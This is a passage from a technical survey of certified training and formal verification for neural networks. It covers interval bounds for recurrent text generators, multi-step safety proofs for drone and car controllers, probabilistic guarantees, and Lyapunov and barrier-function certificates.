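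Wang and colleagues ran it on a small captioner for images containing one to three handwritten digits. The captioner lists the digits from left to right and then stops. Its decoder is a recurrent network with ReLUs and a hidden state of 32 numbers, and it reached 91.2% test accuracy. The specification requires the captioner to list no more digits than the image contains. At larger radii, attacks succeeded, and the captioner read one image of "3" as "3, 3, 5, 3".

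With 30 minutes per image, the solver proved the property for most images at very small radii. As the radius grew, it ran out of time more often, leaving many images with neither a proof nor a counterexample. The network had only ordinary training, and Wang and colleagues left training against longer outputs to future work.

### Bounding the choice of a token

The 2019 paper by Dathathri and colleagues combined that training with temporal formulas. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification*, Dathathri's 2020 doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, describes a version of the method and its experiments.

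The method uses interval bound propagation (IBP) at every stage, including the gates of a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. Bounding the output at one step requires bounds on the input and all earlier outputs, so the method works forward from the first token.

At each step, IBP gives every token's score an interval. A token is a possible pick if its upper limit is at least as high as the lower limit of every other token. It is the certain pick if its lower limit is at least as high as every other upper limit. For example:

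| Token | Score interval | With a wider interval for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| B | [1, 1.8] | [1, 2.4] |
| end | [−1, 0.5] | [−1, 0.5] |

In the middle column, A is always picked, so the next step receives A's exact vector. The hidden state is still uncertain, but the token adds no uncertainty. Picking a token can remove uncertainty more completely than any layer of an image classifier does. In the last column, either A or B could be picked, so the next box must contain both vectors.

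The tightness of the bounds also depends on how the method encloses the two tokens. Suppose one coordinate is 4 in A's vector and 5 in B's. The smallest interval containing both values is [4, 5]. If IBP instead represents "A was picked" and "B was picked" as separate numbers, each in [0, 1], multiplies them by the vectors and adds the results, it gets [0, 9], because this includes the cases where the model picks both tokens or neither.

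A hard choice has no useful gradient, so training replaces it with a low-temperature softmax, which divides the scores by a small number before turning them into weights. For scores of 2 and 1.5 and a temperature of 0.1, the higher-scoring token gets a weight of 0.993, close to the 1 that a hard choice would give it. The bounds on these weights follow the same rule as for attention. In the final proof, Dathathri uses the exact rule for possible and certain picks.

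The bounds on the scores then give ω, the lower bound on the formula's satisfaction margin. The training loss is

**task loss − λ·min(ω, τ)**

where λ sets the weight of the specification and τ is a positive target. Apart from a constant, the second term is λ times the certified loss from the previous section, with τ in place of γ. Without the cap at τ, the network could keep improving its margin at the expense of the task. As in image classification, training starts on a small part of the input set and gradually covers the rest.

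### Captions that stop on time

Dathathri first returned to the digit captioner, this time with GRUs. Clean accuracy here is the share of tokens, including the end token, that are correct on unaltered images. The other two columns give the share of test images whose captions were not too long. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Length correct under attack | Length proved correct |
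|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ordinary | 95.9% | 33.5% | 0% |
| 0.1 | adversarial | 94.1% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | certified | 94.9% | 100% | 98.3% |
| 0.5 | ordinary | 95.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | adversarial | 75.6% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | certified | 94.1% | 100% | 99.0% |

Certified training reduced clean accuracy by less than two points, a much smaller drop than for the review classifiers. The comparison with the adversarial rows is weaker than it appears because those runs used a recurrent network with ReLUs instead of GRUs.

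The proofs at a radius of 0.5 are possible because the specification only limits the number of tokens. Changing each pixel by 0.5 can turn any image entirely grey, so no classifier could still recognise the digits. Dathathri reports that the network handles such large changes by predicting at most one digit. Since every image contains at least one, a one-digit caption is never too long, even if the digit is wrong. The network can therefore satisfy the specification on unclear images and still list all the digits on clean ones.

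Dathathri also compared certified training directly with the integer program, training a ReLU version of the captioner at a radius of 0.3 and verifying it with IBP.

| Radius | Ordinary training, integer program | Certified training, IBP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 83.00% proved | 99.01% proved |
| 0.02 | none | 98.95% proved |
| 0.3 | none | 94.3% proved |

The largest radius with proofs grew by a factor of 150 because certified training produced a network whose proofs require little computation. The two columns concern different networks, and on the same network the integer program could prove anything IBP can, given enough time. Certified training lowered clean accuracy from 96.4% to 93.9%. The two research groups also scaled pixels differently, which might change the radii by a factor of two, too little to explain the increase.

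### The charging robot

The charging robot of the earlier sections has a counterpart in Dathathri's second task. A vacuum-cleaning robot moves around a square room divided into 25 cells and earns a reward for visiting dirty ones. It must also recharge often enough:

**G[0,10] F[0,3] charge**

At each step, the controller moves the robot exactly one cell up, down, left or right. The robot starts within a radius ε of the centre of a 5-unit-wide cell. The robot's battery and the amount of dirt are also slightly uncertain.

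Choosing a move resembles choosing a token. If the same move has the highest score everywhere in the box of positions, the box shifts by one cell and keeps its size, so the wrapping effect does not arise. If either of two moves could have the highest score, the new box must contain both destinations. For example, a robot at (2.5, 2.5) that might go right or up ends at (7.5, 2.5) or (2.5, 7.5), but the smallest box containing both points is the whole square with those points at opposite corners. This larger box makes the next move even less certain.

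Dathathri trained five controllers with each method and divided every starting region into 100 smaller boxes before verification. The table gives the average share of the 25 cells for which IBP proved the rule.

| Training | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 15.8% | 64.9% | 77.6% | 99.2% | 12.85 |
| reward for obeying the rule | 39.1% | 74.3% | 83.2% | 100% | 12.76 |
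| certified | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12.71 |

None of the controllers broke the rule in simulations from a million random starting positions, so testing gave no reason to prefer one over another. The missing proofs for the ordinary controllers could mean that these controllers break the rule in rare cases, or that they never break it but the bounds were too loose to prove this.

Certified training lowered the reward by only about 1%. It used starting regions with a radius of at most 0.015, but the proofs worked up to a radius of 1. The task partly explains this easy success, because the robot has only four moves, the training program has an exact model of each one, and positions do not drift between steps. With continuous steering, the box could grow in many more ways.

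### A language model that does not repeat itself

For the third task, Dathathri trained a small language model on Shakespeare and required it never to output any of the 100 most frequent words twice in a row. Each of these words has its own formula, G(word → X not word), which applies over samples of 10 tokens. The input set contained about 25.8 million opening phrases built from a template, such as "Our lord yielded and their king left".

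A box can enclose this whole set. At each position in the phrase, the box spans the smallest to the largest value of each coordinate among the words the template allows there. IBP propagates the box through the phrase and then through the ten generated tokens.

The comparison included a model trained on randomly chosen phrases from the set, with a penalty for any repetition. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 150 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 150 equally likely words.

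| Training | Perplexity | Phrases followed by a repetition | Model runs needed to check all phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 153.63 | 17.9 million | 25.7 million |
| random phrases | 174.89 | 0 | 25.7 million |
| certified | 228.91 | 0 | about 2 |

The ordinary model repeated itself after about 69% of the phrases. Certified training eliminated the repetition, and IBP could prove this in under 0.4 seconds. But training on random phrases also eliminated it and raised perplexity much less. Checking all 25.8 million phrases took over 50 minutes, which is slower than IBP but still practical for proving the property once.

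A larger set of phrases would change the balance. Adding two more positions with 30 possible words each would multiply the number of phrases by 900, and checking them one by one would take about a month. IBP would take only slightly longer, since the phrase would grow by only two words. But its bounds might become too loose to prove anything, and training would also have to compensate for that.

The perplexity figure also doesn't show how the certified model avoids repetition. A single box has to cover phrases about kings, nurses and archbishops. The proof is easiest if the phrase has little effect on the next ten words, and a model that wrote the same ten words after every phrase would pass.

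### Larger text generators

In 2019, Jia and colleagues called it an open question whether IBP could give useful bounds for tasks such as translation, where a model reads one sequence and writes another. Dathathri's language model is a partial answer, since it reads a phrase and writes a continuation that is proven to follow a rule. But it is much smaller than the translation model that Wang and colleagues attacked in the same period. Dathathri's model has two layers of 64 units and a vocabulary of 2,500 words, and it writes ten tokens. The translation model has four layers of 1,024 units and a vocabulary of 36,548 tokens, and it writes much longer outputs.

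With a larger vocabulary, the pick is less often certain, because one other token with a high enough upper limit is enough to make it uncertain. In that case, a verifier could split on the token and follow each possibility separately, which keeps each token's vector exact. But if two tokens are possible at every step, there are 1,024 continuations after ten steps and about 10^15 after 50.

Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, replace recurrent memory with attention to earlier tokens. The interval rules that Jia and colleagues derived for products and softmax apply to attention too. However, their classifier applies attention only once, to compare two sentences, while a transformer stacks many attention layers. Each layer multiplies uncertain values by uncertain attention weights, so the intervals can widen rapidly with depth.

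The method is also limited to greedy decoding. Chatbots often sample tokens at random, with probabilities computed from the scores. Softmax gives every token some chance, so a repetition or a missing end token is always possible, and a proof can at best bound its probability. Dathathri suggests extending the method to such probabilistic guarantees, for example for top-k sampling, which picks at random from the k tokens with the highest scores. A verifier could also treat all k tokens as possible picks and prove the rule for every continuation, but the number of continuations would grow just as quickly.

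A few lines of code can enforce the two text rules tested here much more simply than certified training, by stopping a generator after n tokens or preventing it from repeating the word it has just written. Both guarantees hold for any input, model and sampling method, as with the corrected predictions in STLnet. But the code changes the text without regard to its meaning, so a translation cut off at 50 tokens may lack its last clause. Certified training would be more useful for rules that a program cannot enforce by editing tokens, such as a requirement about meaning, but someone would first have to write that requirement as a formula over the model's scores.

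## Controllers verified over a fixed number of steps

Most controllers output continuous quantities, such as a steering angle or a rotor's thrust, rather than choosing among four moves as Dathathri's vacuum robot does. Their designers often have only an approximate model of the plant, the physical system under control. Researchers have still proved safety for models of cars and drones over 15 to 80 steps.

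### Unrolling the loop

Write F for the plant model and π for the controller. One turn of the loop is

**s(t+1) = F(s(t), π(s(t)))**

If the function F that maps each state to the next is a neural network, chaining k copies of it gives one deep network that outputs the state at step k. The controller is safe for K steps if this state lies outside the unsafe set for every start in the input set and every k from 1 to K. Verifying this means checking K networks of increasing depth.

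Feedback makes IBP's boxes especially loose. Suppose the plant adds the action to the state, and the controller chooses a = −s/2. Each step halves the state, so a start in [−1, 1] leads to [−0.5, 0.5]. IBP bounds the action by [−0.5, 0.5] and adds this to [−1, 1] to get [−1.5, 1.5]. It ignores how the action depends on the state, so it includes cases where the controller pushes a positive state further from zero. After ten steps, the true range is about ±0.001 and IBP's is about ±58. Linear bounds track how the action depends on the state, so they are exact in this example.

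### Lengthening the horizon one step at a time

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, train controllers with linear bounds from α,β-CROWN. They want a controller that earns a high reward, stays safe in simulation for a whole 500-step episode, and provably stays safe for the first K steps. They assume the plant model is a known ReLU network.

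Training starts from a controller that has already learned by ordinary safe reinforcement learning, which rewards progress on the task and penalises unsafe states in sampled runs. The program divides the starting region into cells, mainly along the coordinates that appear in the safety rules, such as position and angle. It then works through K phases. In phase k, the verifier bounds the state at step k for every cell and picks out the cells whose bounds touch the unsafe set. The controller trains on

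**L = L_SafeRL + λ·L_Bound**

L_SafeRL is the ordinary loss from sampled runs, and L_Bound measures how far the bounds reach into the unsafe set. For an obstacle between a and b on a line, and a position with bounds [l, u], the penalty is max(u − a, 0) × max(b − l, 0). With an obstacle at [2, 3] and bounds of [1.2, 2.4], this is 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72. The penalty reaches zero once u falls to 2 or l rises to 3. The program adjusts λ, up to a set maximum, to keep the second term at a fixed fraction of the first. A phase ends when every cell passes or training reaches the maximum number of rounds.

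A change that makes step 30 verifiable can invalidate the proof for step 7. So at the end of each phase, the program stores the cells whose bounds come close to the unsafe set, along with their step numbers. Later phases include these cells in L_Bound.

Backpropagating through bounds for dozens of steps would need more memory than a typical GPU has. Wu and colleagues therefore split the horizon into segments. The verifier encloses the state at the end of each segment in a box and starts the next segment from that box, so the gradient passes only through the last segment. Each new box discards the dependence between coordinates, which brings back some of the wrapping effect, but only where segments meet.

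Training alone does not guarantee that every cell passes verification, because a phase can run out of rounds with some cells still failing, and later updates can cause a cell outside the store to fail. The program therefore verifies the finished controller on every cell over all K steps. If any cells fail, it groups them by the rules they might break, fine-tunes a copy of the controller for each group, and verifies again. It repeats this until every cell has a verified controller. In use, the robot looks up the controller for its starting cell.

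The proof covers only the steps up to K. It could be repeated indefinitely if it also showed that the robot returns to the starting region by step K, but Wu and colleagues do not require this.

### From 15 to 80 steps

Wu and colleagues compared their method with five versions of safe reinforcement learning that train without bounds. They verified their own controllers over the entire starting region for the values of K below. Each baseline column gives the best result from any of the five, so different columns may come from different baselines.

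| Task | State variables | K | Baselines: share of region proved for K steps | Baselines: longest proof for whole region | Reward | Best baseline reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 99.8% | 8 steps | 214 | 383 |
| Car among moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 82.6% | 13 steps | 401 | 393 |
| Drone in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 60.4% | 14 steps | 401 | 411 |
| Drone in a plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 57.1% | 8 steps | 364 | 374 |
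| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 41.1% | 4 steps | 122 | 145 |

The verified horizons differ most in lane following, at 80 steps against 8, but a baseline could also be verified for 80 steps on all but 0.2% of the region. Covering that remaining 0.2% reduced the reward by 44%. The drone results are stronger evidence for the method because the baselines were left unverified on large parts of the region and the new controllers lost little reward in the planar case.

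These horizons are short in real time. A drone step lasts 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps are one second and 15 steps are 0.3 seconds. In addition to the proofs, Wu and colleagues sampled ten million starting states for each task and found no violations within 500 steps. In the three-dimensional task, the safest baseline avoided violations from only 88.3% of starting states.

Wu and colleagues also tested two parts of the method separately. Using several controllers raised the proved share from 97.6% to 100% for the drone with fixed obstacles, and from 74.7% to 100% in three dimensions. Cutting the horizon into segments mainly saved time. For lane following with a 20-step horizon, 20 rounds of training on one cell took 25 seconds instead of 186. They did not test training without the gradual phases or the store of hard cells, so their experiments don't show how much either contributes.

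### Keeping the dependence between coordinates

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, avoid drawing a new box between steps. Their program, DiffReach, writes the possible states as

**c + Az + I**

Here z is the uncertain starting values, the matrix A describes how the current state depends on them, and I is a box containing the remaining error. CROWN bounds the controller's output between two lines with the same slope, so the output can be written in this form too. In the halving example, the state z and the action −z/2 sum to z/2, with no error.

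DiffReach can also enclose the path between control steps. A proof that covers only the states at each step would miss a drone collision that happens between steps.

The training loss is the ordinary prediction or tracking loss plus a penalty on the total width of the enclosures. As in Wu and colleagues' method, the horizon grows during training. The starting radius shrinks towards its target, whereas in image classification the radius grows. On a block-pushing task and a quadrotor, this training gave much tighter enclosures with only slightly worse tracking and prediction. However, a narrow enclosure can overlap an obstacle, so safety needs a separate check.

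The bounds work on fairly large systems. For six linked drones with a total of 72 state variables, DiffReach enclosed 100 steps in 0.2 seconds, and the position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs. Long horizons remain difficult. When Shen and Chou ran a trained quadrotor controller for five times the usual horizon, the median enclosure had 18.6 times the volume of the region that sampled runs reached. This median excludes the 42% of runs whose enclosure was infinite. Splitting the starting angles into eight parts reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite enclosures to 24%.

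### Long tasks without a proof

Training can cover much longer horizons when it doesn't compute bounds. Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Learning based Policy Optimization for Temporal Logic Tasks*, train controllers on the satisfaction margin of an STL formula over as many as 1,500 steps. They also unroll the loop, but they simulate from individual starting states instead of bounding a set of states.

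At this length, the gradient can explode or vanish as it passes through hundreds of copies of the controller. Controller network dropout addresses this by freezing the controller at randomly chosen steps. The program first simulates the run and records every action. When it computes the gradient, it treats the actions at the frozen steps as constants, so the weights affect the result through only a few steps. It makes a new random choice at each update so that different steps contribute to the gradient.

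The choice is only partly random, because the program always keeps the critical step, which sets the margin's value. If following that step's gradient does not raise the margin, the program tries smaller updates, then switches to a smooth margin that depends on every step.

In one task, a drone must fly around a building and land on a moving platform within 1,500 steps, or 75 seconds. Training succeeded in 84 updates, which took just over seven minutes on a laptop. Without freezing, the margin was −4.52 after 300 updates, and without the critical step it was −0.74. The method helps only on long tasks. For a simple car with a horizon of 100 steps, training took 9 seconds with ordinary gradients and at least 79 seconds with the new method. At 1,000 steps, training with ordinary gradients did not succeed within 8,000 updates, while the new method succeeded in about half an hour.

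For the landing task, training used nine starting states, the corners and centre of the starting region. A positive margin at these states does not prove that the margin is positive elsewhere in the region. In *Worst-case Satisfaction of STL Specifications Using Feedforward Neural Network Controllers*, Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2020) instead choose the weights to maximise the smallest margin over the whole region, using falsification during training to search for the starting state where the margin is smallest. On models of a vehicle and a quadrotor, this cut training time by more than half compared with their baseline. But the search may miss a worse starting state, so, like adversarial training, it gives no guarantee.

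Both methods would need a lower bound on the margin over the whole starting region. In principle, a verifier could compute one from the unrolled loop and a network that encodes the formula. But unrolling the landing task's 1,500 steps turns the controller's 50 hidden neurons into 75,000, not counting the plant or the formula. Hashemi and colleagues expect depth, state dimension and the smooth activations they use to make such a proof difficult.

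They instead use a statistical check that simulates 100,000 random starts. If at most nine violate the formula, they conclude with 99.5% confidence that at least 99.98% of starts satisfy it. This result covers starts drawn from the same distribution and run on the same plant model, and it does not identify which starts may violate the formula.

### A limit on the probability of failure

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, need no plant model at all. They begin with a cautious controller that chooses its actions at random from a distribution, and run it many times to find an upper limit ε on its probability of violating the specification. They then allow a new, faster controller to differ from the cautious one, provided that no action ever becomes more than α times as likely. Over T steps, the new controller's probability of a violation is at most

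**ε·α^T**

The probability of any single run that violates the specification is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, its actions and the plant's responses. Changing the controller changes only the T action probabilities, each by a factor of at most α. Adding up the probabilities of all violating runs gives the bound. The argument works for any temporal formula whose truth depends only on those T steps.

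During training, the program replaces every action distribution that violates the α limit with the nearest one that satisfies it. The bound therefore holds for each version of the controller that runs, even before training ends.

The exponent makes the bound weak. Cloete and colleagues tested a robot that had to reach a goal within 21 steps without entering a hazard, with ε = 0.009. At α = 1.12, the bound rose to about 0.1, while the average successful run shortened only from 14.0 steps to 13.7. At α = 1.25, the bound was too close to 1 to be useful, although 1,000 test runs supported a limit of about 0.025. With 100 steps instead of 21, α would have to stay below 1.05 for the bound to be useful. Cloete and colleagues had already made each control step ten times longer to keep T small.

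A K-step proof shows that no trajectory from the starting region violates the specification within K steps, but it holds only for the plant model. SPoRt's bound applies to the system that produced the runs, though it leaves some risk of violation.

### When the plant differs from its model

The main objection to the K-step proofs is that they apply to a network that imitates the plant, not to the plant itself. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues use a network with two layers of only 6 to 16 ReLUs each and do not bound its error, so the real drone may hit an obstacle that the modeled drone avoids.

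Even a feedback controller can fail when the system differs slightly from its training model. In a navigation task, Hashemi and colleagues trained a feedback controller on an exact model, then added small random disturbances at each step. The controller satisfied its formula in only 65.4% of runs. After they trained it with the disturbances, it did so in 94.4%.

To repair a proof, suppose the model's prediction for the next state is always within δ of the truth. The verifier can then widen its enclosure by δ at every step. If one turn of the loop can stretch the distance between two states by a factor of g, the total error after K steps is at most

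**δ(1 + g + g² + … + g^(K−1))**

With δ = 1 millimetre and K = 50, this is about 1 centimetre for g = 0.9, 5 centimetres for g = 1, and 1.16 metres for g = 1.1. A controller can tolerate model error over a long horizon if it pulls nearby states together, but not if it lets them drift apart. Training should therefore include the extra width from the start, since a controller verified only on the exact model may have no margin for model error.

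Finding δ is harder than adding it. If the designer trusts the equations of motion, a verifier can bound the difference between the equations and the network over the whole region. DiffReach can also work with the equations directly, which removes the network's error. Neither approach accounts for wind or a worn motor unless the equations include them.

Deriving a strict error bound from measurements alone requires an assumption about how quickly the error can change between samples, which the data cannot confirm. The samples must also be dense. Taking ten values of each state variable and action gives 10^8 combinations for the planar drone, which has six state variables and two actions, and 10^16 for the three-dimensional drone, which has twelve and four. Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, is another option, but it restricts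 the designer to one type of model.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) drops these assumptions and accepts a probabilistic guarantee. Wu and Vorobeychik, two of its four authors, also developed the K-step training method. The paper's method, ReCORS, uses conformal prediction, which turns past errors into a margin for future ones. The researchers run the finished controller 1,000 times on the plant and compare each run with the model's prediction. They then set margins around the predictions wide enough that a new run will stay within them at every step with at least 90% probability. This holds for any plant, even one that behaves randomly, if the new run comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones.

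The verifier then checks whether the widened predictions avoid the unsafe set for another 2,000 random starts. If a share v of the n starts passes, the lower bound on the probability of safety is

**(v − √(ln(2/δ′)/(2n))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ′)**

α = 0.1 is the allowed chance that a run leaves the widened prediction, and δ′ = 0.05 allows for an unlucky sample of starts. Even if all 2,000 starts pass, the formula gives only 0.83. It assumes that the 90% chance of staying within the widened prediction holds from every starting state, while conformal prediction normally guarantees it only on average. With an average guarantee, one must subtract α from the first factor instead of multiplying that factor by 1 − α, which makes little difference when nearly all starts pass.

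Ma and colleagues' method, ReCORS, trains the controller together with a model of the system it controls, using another network to predict how wide the margins must be. The horizon gets longer as training proceeds. For a cart balancing a pole, ReCORS guaranteed a high probability of safety for at least 50 steps, while no baseline had a useful guarantee beyond 20. Two baselines matched its guarantees in the drone tasks, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still.

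All these plants were simulated, so 1,000 runs were easy to do. On a real machine, someone would have to run the controller 1,000 times before getting any guarantee, and some of those runs might end in a crash. Retraining the controller or changing where it starts changes the distribution of runs, so the measurements have to be repeated.

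## Controllers verified for unlimited time

A proof for K steps does not cover step K+1, and extending it means bounding a deeper network. The alternative is to prove a condition on a single step that, applied repeatedly, covers every later step. This requires a certificate, a function of the state that measures how far the system is from its target or from danger. Designers often train the certificate as a second neural network alongside the controller.

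### One step, repeated

Write g for one turn of the loop, so that s(t+1) = g(s(t)). A Lyapunov function V proves that the system settles at a target state. It must satisfy two conditions:

**V is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else**

**V(g(s)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(s), for a fixed κ between 0 and 1**

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic definition, which requires only that V fall at each step whenever the state is not at the target. The constant κ also sets a minimum rate of decrease. Each step multiplies V by at most 1 − κ, so by induction V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value after t steps. With κ = 0.1, V drops below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps and keeps shrinking towards 0, which it reaches only at the target.

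A barrier function B proves that the system never enters an unsafe set. It has three conditions: B is at least 0 at every starting state, B is negative at every unsafe state, and if B(s) ≥ 0 then B(g(s)) ≥ 0. B is therefore at least 0 at the start, and each step keeps it there, which makes the states where B ≥ 0 an invariant. For a system that moves continuously, the third condition becomes a limit on how fast B can fall:

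**rate of change of B ≥ −αB**

B then shrinks no faster than e^(−αt), so it never crosses zero.

The rotating recurrence that defeated IBP is a good example of both. Without inputs, each step replaces (s₁, s₂) with 0.6(s₁ + s₂, s₂ − s₁). Let V be the squared length, s₁² + s₂². At the next step, V is

**0.36(s₁ + s₂)² + 0.36(s₂ − s₁)² = 0.72(s₁² + s₂²)**

Starting from (3, 4), V falls from 25 to 18, then 12.96, then 9.33. One line of algebra proves that the system converges to zero from every starting state.

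Each input moves the state by at most a further 0.71e. A state within 5e of the origin therefore moves to a distance of at most 0.85 × 5e + 0.71e = 4.96e, so B(s) = 5e − (length of s) is a barrier function and a state that starts in the disc of radius 5e never leaves it. No upright box has this property. Both radii of such a box, r₁ and r₂, would have to be at least 0.6(r₁ + r₂) + 0.5e, and adding the two inequalities gives r₁ + r₂ ≥ 1.2(r₁ + r₂) + e, which is impossible. The proof therefore depends on the certificate having the right shape, which is a reason to train the certificate.

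### Checking a region instead of a trajectory

A verifier can treat the controller, the plant and the certificate as one function and bound it over a box of states. For a Lyapunov function, the verifier has to prove that (1 − κ)V(s) − V(g(s)) is never negative. This expression contains one copy of the controller and one of the plant, however long the system runs.

Even IBP can sometimes do this. In the previous section's example, the plant added the action to the state, the controller output −s/2, and IBP's range grew to ±58 after ten steps. With V(s) = |s| and a box [l, u] of positive states, IBP bounds the next state for the same system by [l − u/2, u − l/2]. This bound proves that V falls from every state in the box if u is less than 1.5l. The box [0.5, 1] fails this test, but [0.7, 1] passes. Twelve passing boxes are enough to cover the states from 0.01 to 1, and twelve more cover the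 corresponding negative states.

The boxes must get smaller as they approach the target, and no finite number of them reaches it. Verifiers therefore allow a small tolerance. In one example, Li and colleagues use κ = 0.1 and a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, and prove that V(g(s)) < 0.9V(s) + 10⁻⁶. This guarantees that V falls to about 10⁻⁵, but not that it reaches 0.

A state near the edge of the box may step outside it, where the verifier has not checked the condition. The proof therefore covers only the set of states in the box with V below some threshold ρ, a set known as the region of attraction. For every state in the box, the verifier checks that either V(s) ≥ ρ, or V falls fast enough and the next state is still in the box. Li and colleagues note that requiring V to fall throughout the box would often reject valid certificates.

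### CT-BaB

Most earlier methods trained the controller and its Lyapunov function on counterexamples, repeatedly searching for states that violated the Lyapunov condition and training on those states. Like adversarial training, this removes the violations that the search can find but does not tighten the verifier's bounds.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train on the bounds themselves. Their method, CT-BaB, measures the violation at a state s by

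**min(ρ − V(s), excess of V(g(s)) over (1 − κ)V(s) + distance of g(s) outside the box)**

The second term is never negative, and it is zero when V falls fast enough and the next state stays in the box. The minimum is therefore zero or less exactly when the state satisfies the condition. CROWN uses IBP bounds on the hidden neurons to compute an upper bound on this violation over a box, and the loss penalises any positive upper bound.

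The boxes have to cover the whole region of interest, unlike in image classification, and a single bound over all of it would be far too loose. CT-BaB starts from a grid of tens of thousands of boxes. After each pass through them, it halves every box whose bound still fails, along the coordinate whose split gives the lowest loss. The smallest boxes therefore end up where the condition is hardest to prove. For a drone with six state variables, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million.

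The loss also penalises the worst violation that PGD finds in each box, which helps training remove real counterexamples early. Another term penalises large values of V at random states until a chosen share of those states lies in the region of attraction. Without this term, training could satisfy the condition by making V exceed ρ almost everywhere, which would leave almost no region of attraction.

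When training ends, at least 94% of the boxes already have a proof. α,β-CROWN then verifies the whole region, starting from the training boxes instead of the original large box. The table compares CT-BaB with a 2024 counterexample-guided method by Yang and colleagues. It gives the size of the proved region as a share of the volume of CT-BaB's box.

| System | State variables | Region: counterexamples | Region: CT-BaB | Verification: counterexamples | Verification: CT-BaB |
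|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 42% | 88% | 33 s | 1.8 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 51% | 58% | 39 s | 3.0 s |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 27% | 52% | 94 s | 5.3 s |
| Drone in a plane | 6 | 0.06% | 1.0% | 1.1 hours | 49 s |
| Drone in a plane, lidar only | 8 | 0.0007% | 0.1% | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours |

In the last row, the controller receives only four distance readings, and another network estimates the state from them. The eight variables are the drone's four state variables and the error in the estimate of each.

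Reusing the boxes made verification much faster for this system. Without them, α,β-CROWN had not finished after 12 hours. CT-BaB's shorter verification times don't include its extra training, though. For the six-variable drone, it trained for 1.5 hours instead of 8 minutes, which raised the total time from 1.24 hours to 1.51. For the lidar drone, the total fell from 9 hours to 2.8.

Comparing volumes also exaggerates how much the regions changed. The lidar drone's region is 164 times as large by volume, but in eight dimensions that is only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. The percentages are small partly because both drones use a quadratic V, whose level sets are ellipsoids. The largest ellipsoid that fits in a box fills 8% of it in six dimensions and 1.6% in eight, though the proved regions fill much less than that.

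### Barrier functions with a verifier in the loop

Branch-and-bound can also guide training by supplying new training points. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, train a barrier network on sampled states and run a verifier every 20 epochs. The verifier splits the state space into boxes until each one passes or reaches a minimum size. The centres of the boxes that still fail become new training points. This concentrates training on the difficult areas, as in CT-BaB, but the bounds are not part of the loss, so no gradient passes through them.

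A control barrier function requires only that some allowed action satisfies the condition on the rate of change of B. It can therefore filter any controller's actions, replacing each one that violates the condition with the nearest one that satisfies it. To verify that such an action exists, Wang and colleagues bound the network, its gradient and the plant's velocity separately, then combine the worst cases. This method is sound, but it ignores the dependence between the three, so a valid barrier function may still fail verification.

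The test system was a pendulum with two state variables, and the barrier network had 36 hidden neurons. After 200 epochs on fixed data, the network still violated the condition in parts of the state space. Adding the verifier's points gave a full proof after 240 epochs, in 1,214 seconds total. A baseline that used a general-purpose logic solver to find counterexamples ran for 5,312 seconds without reaching a proof, and 0.77% of test points still violated the condition.

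Wang and colleagues also used a barrier network as a filter while a point robot with four state variables learned to reach a goal. The robot had no collisions during training with the filter, but hit the obstacles several times without it. The filter also lowered the final reward, because the barrier network ruled out some safe states. Wang and colleagues report a completed proof only for the pendulum. That proof assumes that the controller can change its action continuously, but a digital controller holds each action until the next update.

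Tighter bounds make it possible to verify larger barrier networks. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gradient between linear functions instead of constants, and divides the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, instead of boxes. The method verified all six of the paper's trained barrier networks. It took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds on two of them, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds for the solver dReal. dReal timed out on two others, including one with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons that the new method verified in 145 seconds.

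Larger networks were not always harder to verify. The largest network needed 9,142 regions, but a smaller one with two layers of 64 neurons needed about three million, and its proof took 36 minutes. Vertovec and colleagues found that most of the splitting happens where B or the condition on its rate of change is close to zero, so a certificate that satisfies its conditions by a wide margin needs fewer regions.

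### Rules with time windows

A standard barrier function keeps the system in a fixed set, but an STL formula may allow different states at different times. *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Input Constraints* (Jagabathula and Jagtap, 2026) therefore trains a barrier function B(s, t) that also depends on time. Its value can change as time passes, as well as when the system moves. If its rate of change stays at or above −αB, the system stays inside a set that changes over time.

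At each moment, this set may contain only states that meet every requirement then in force. For G[12,15] p, p is in force from 12 to 15 seconds. For F[5,8] p, the designer picks a short interval within the window and requires p throughout it. As before, fixing the time in advance makes the rule stricter than the original formula.

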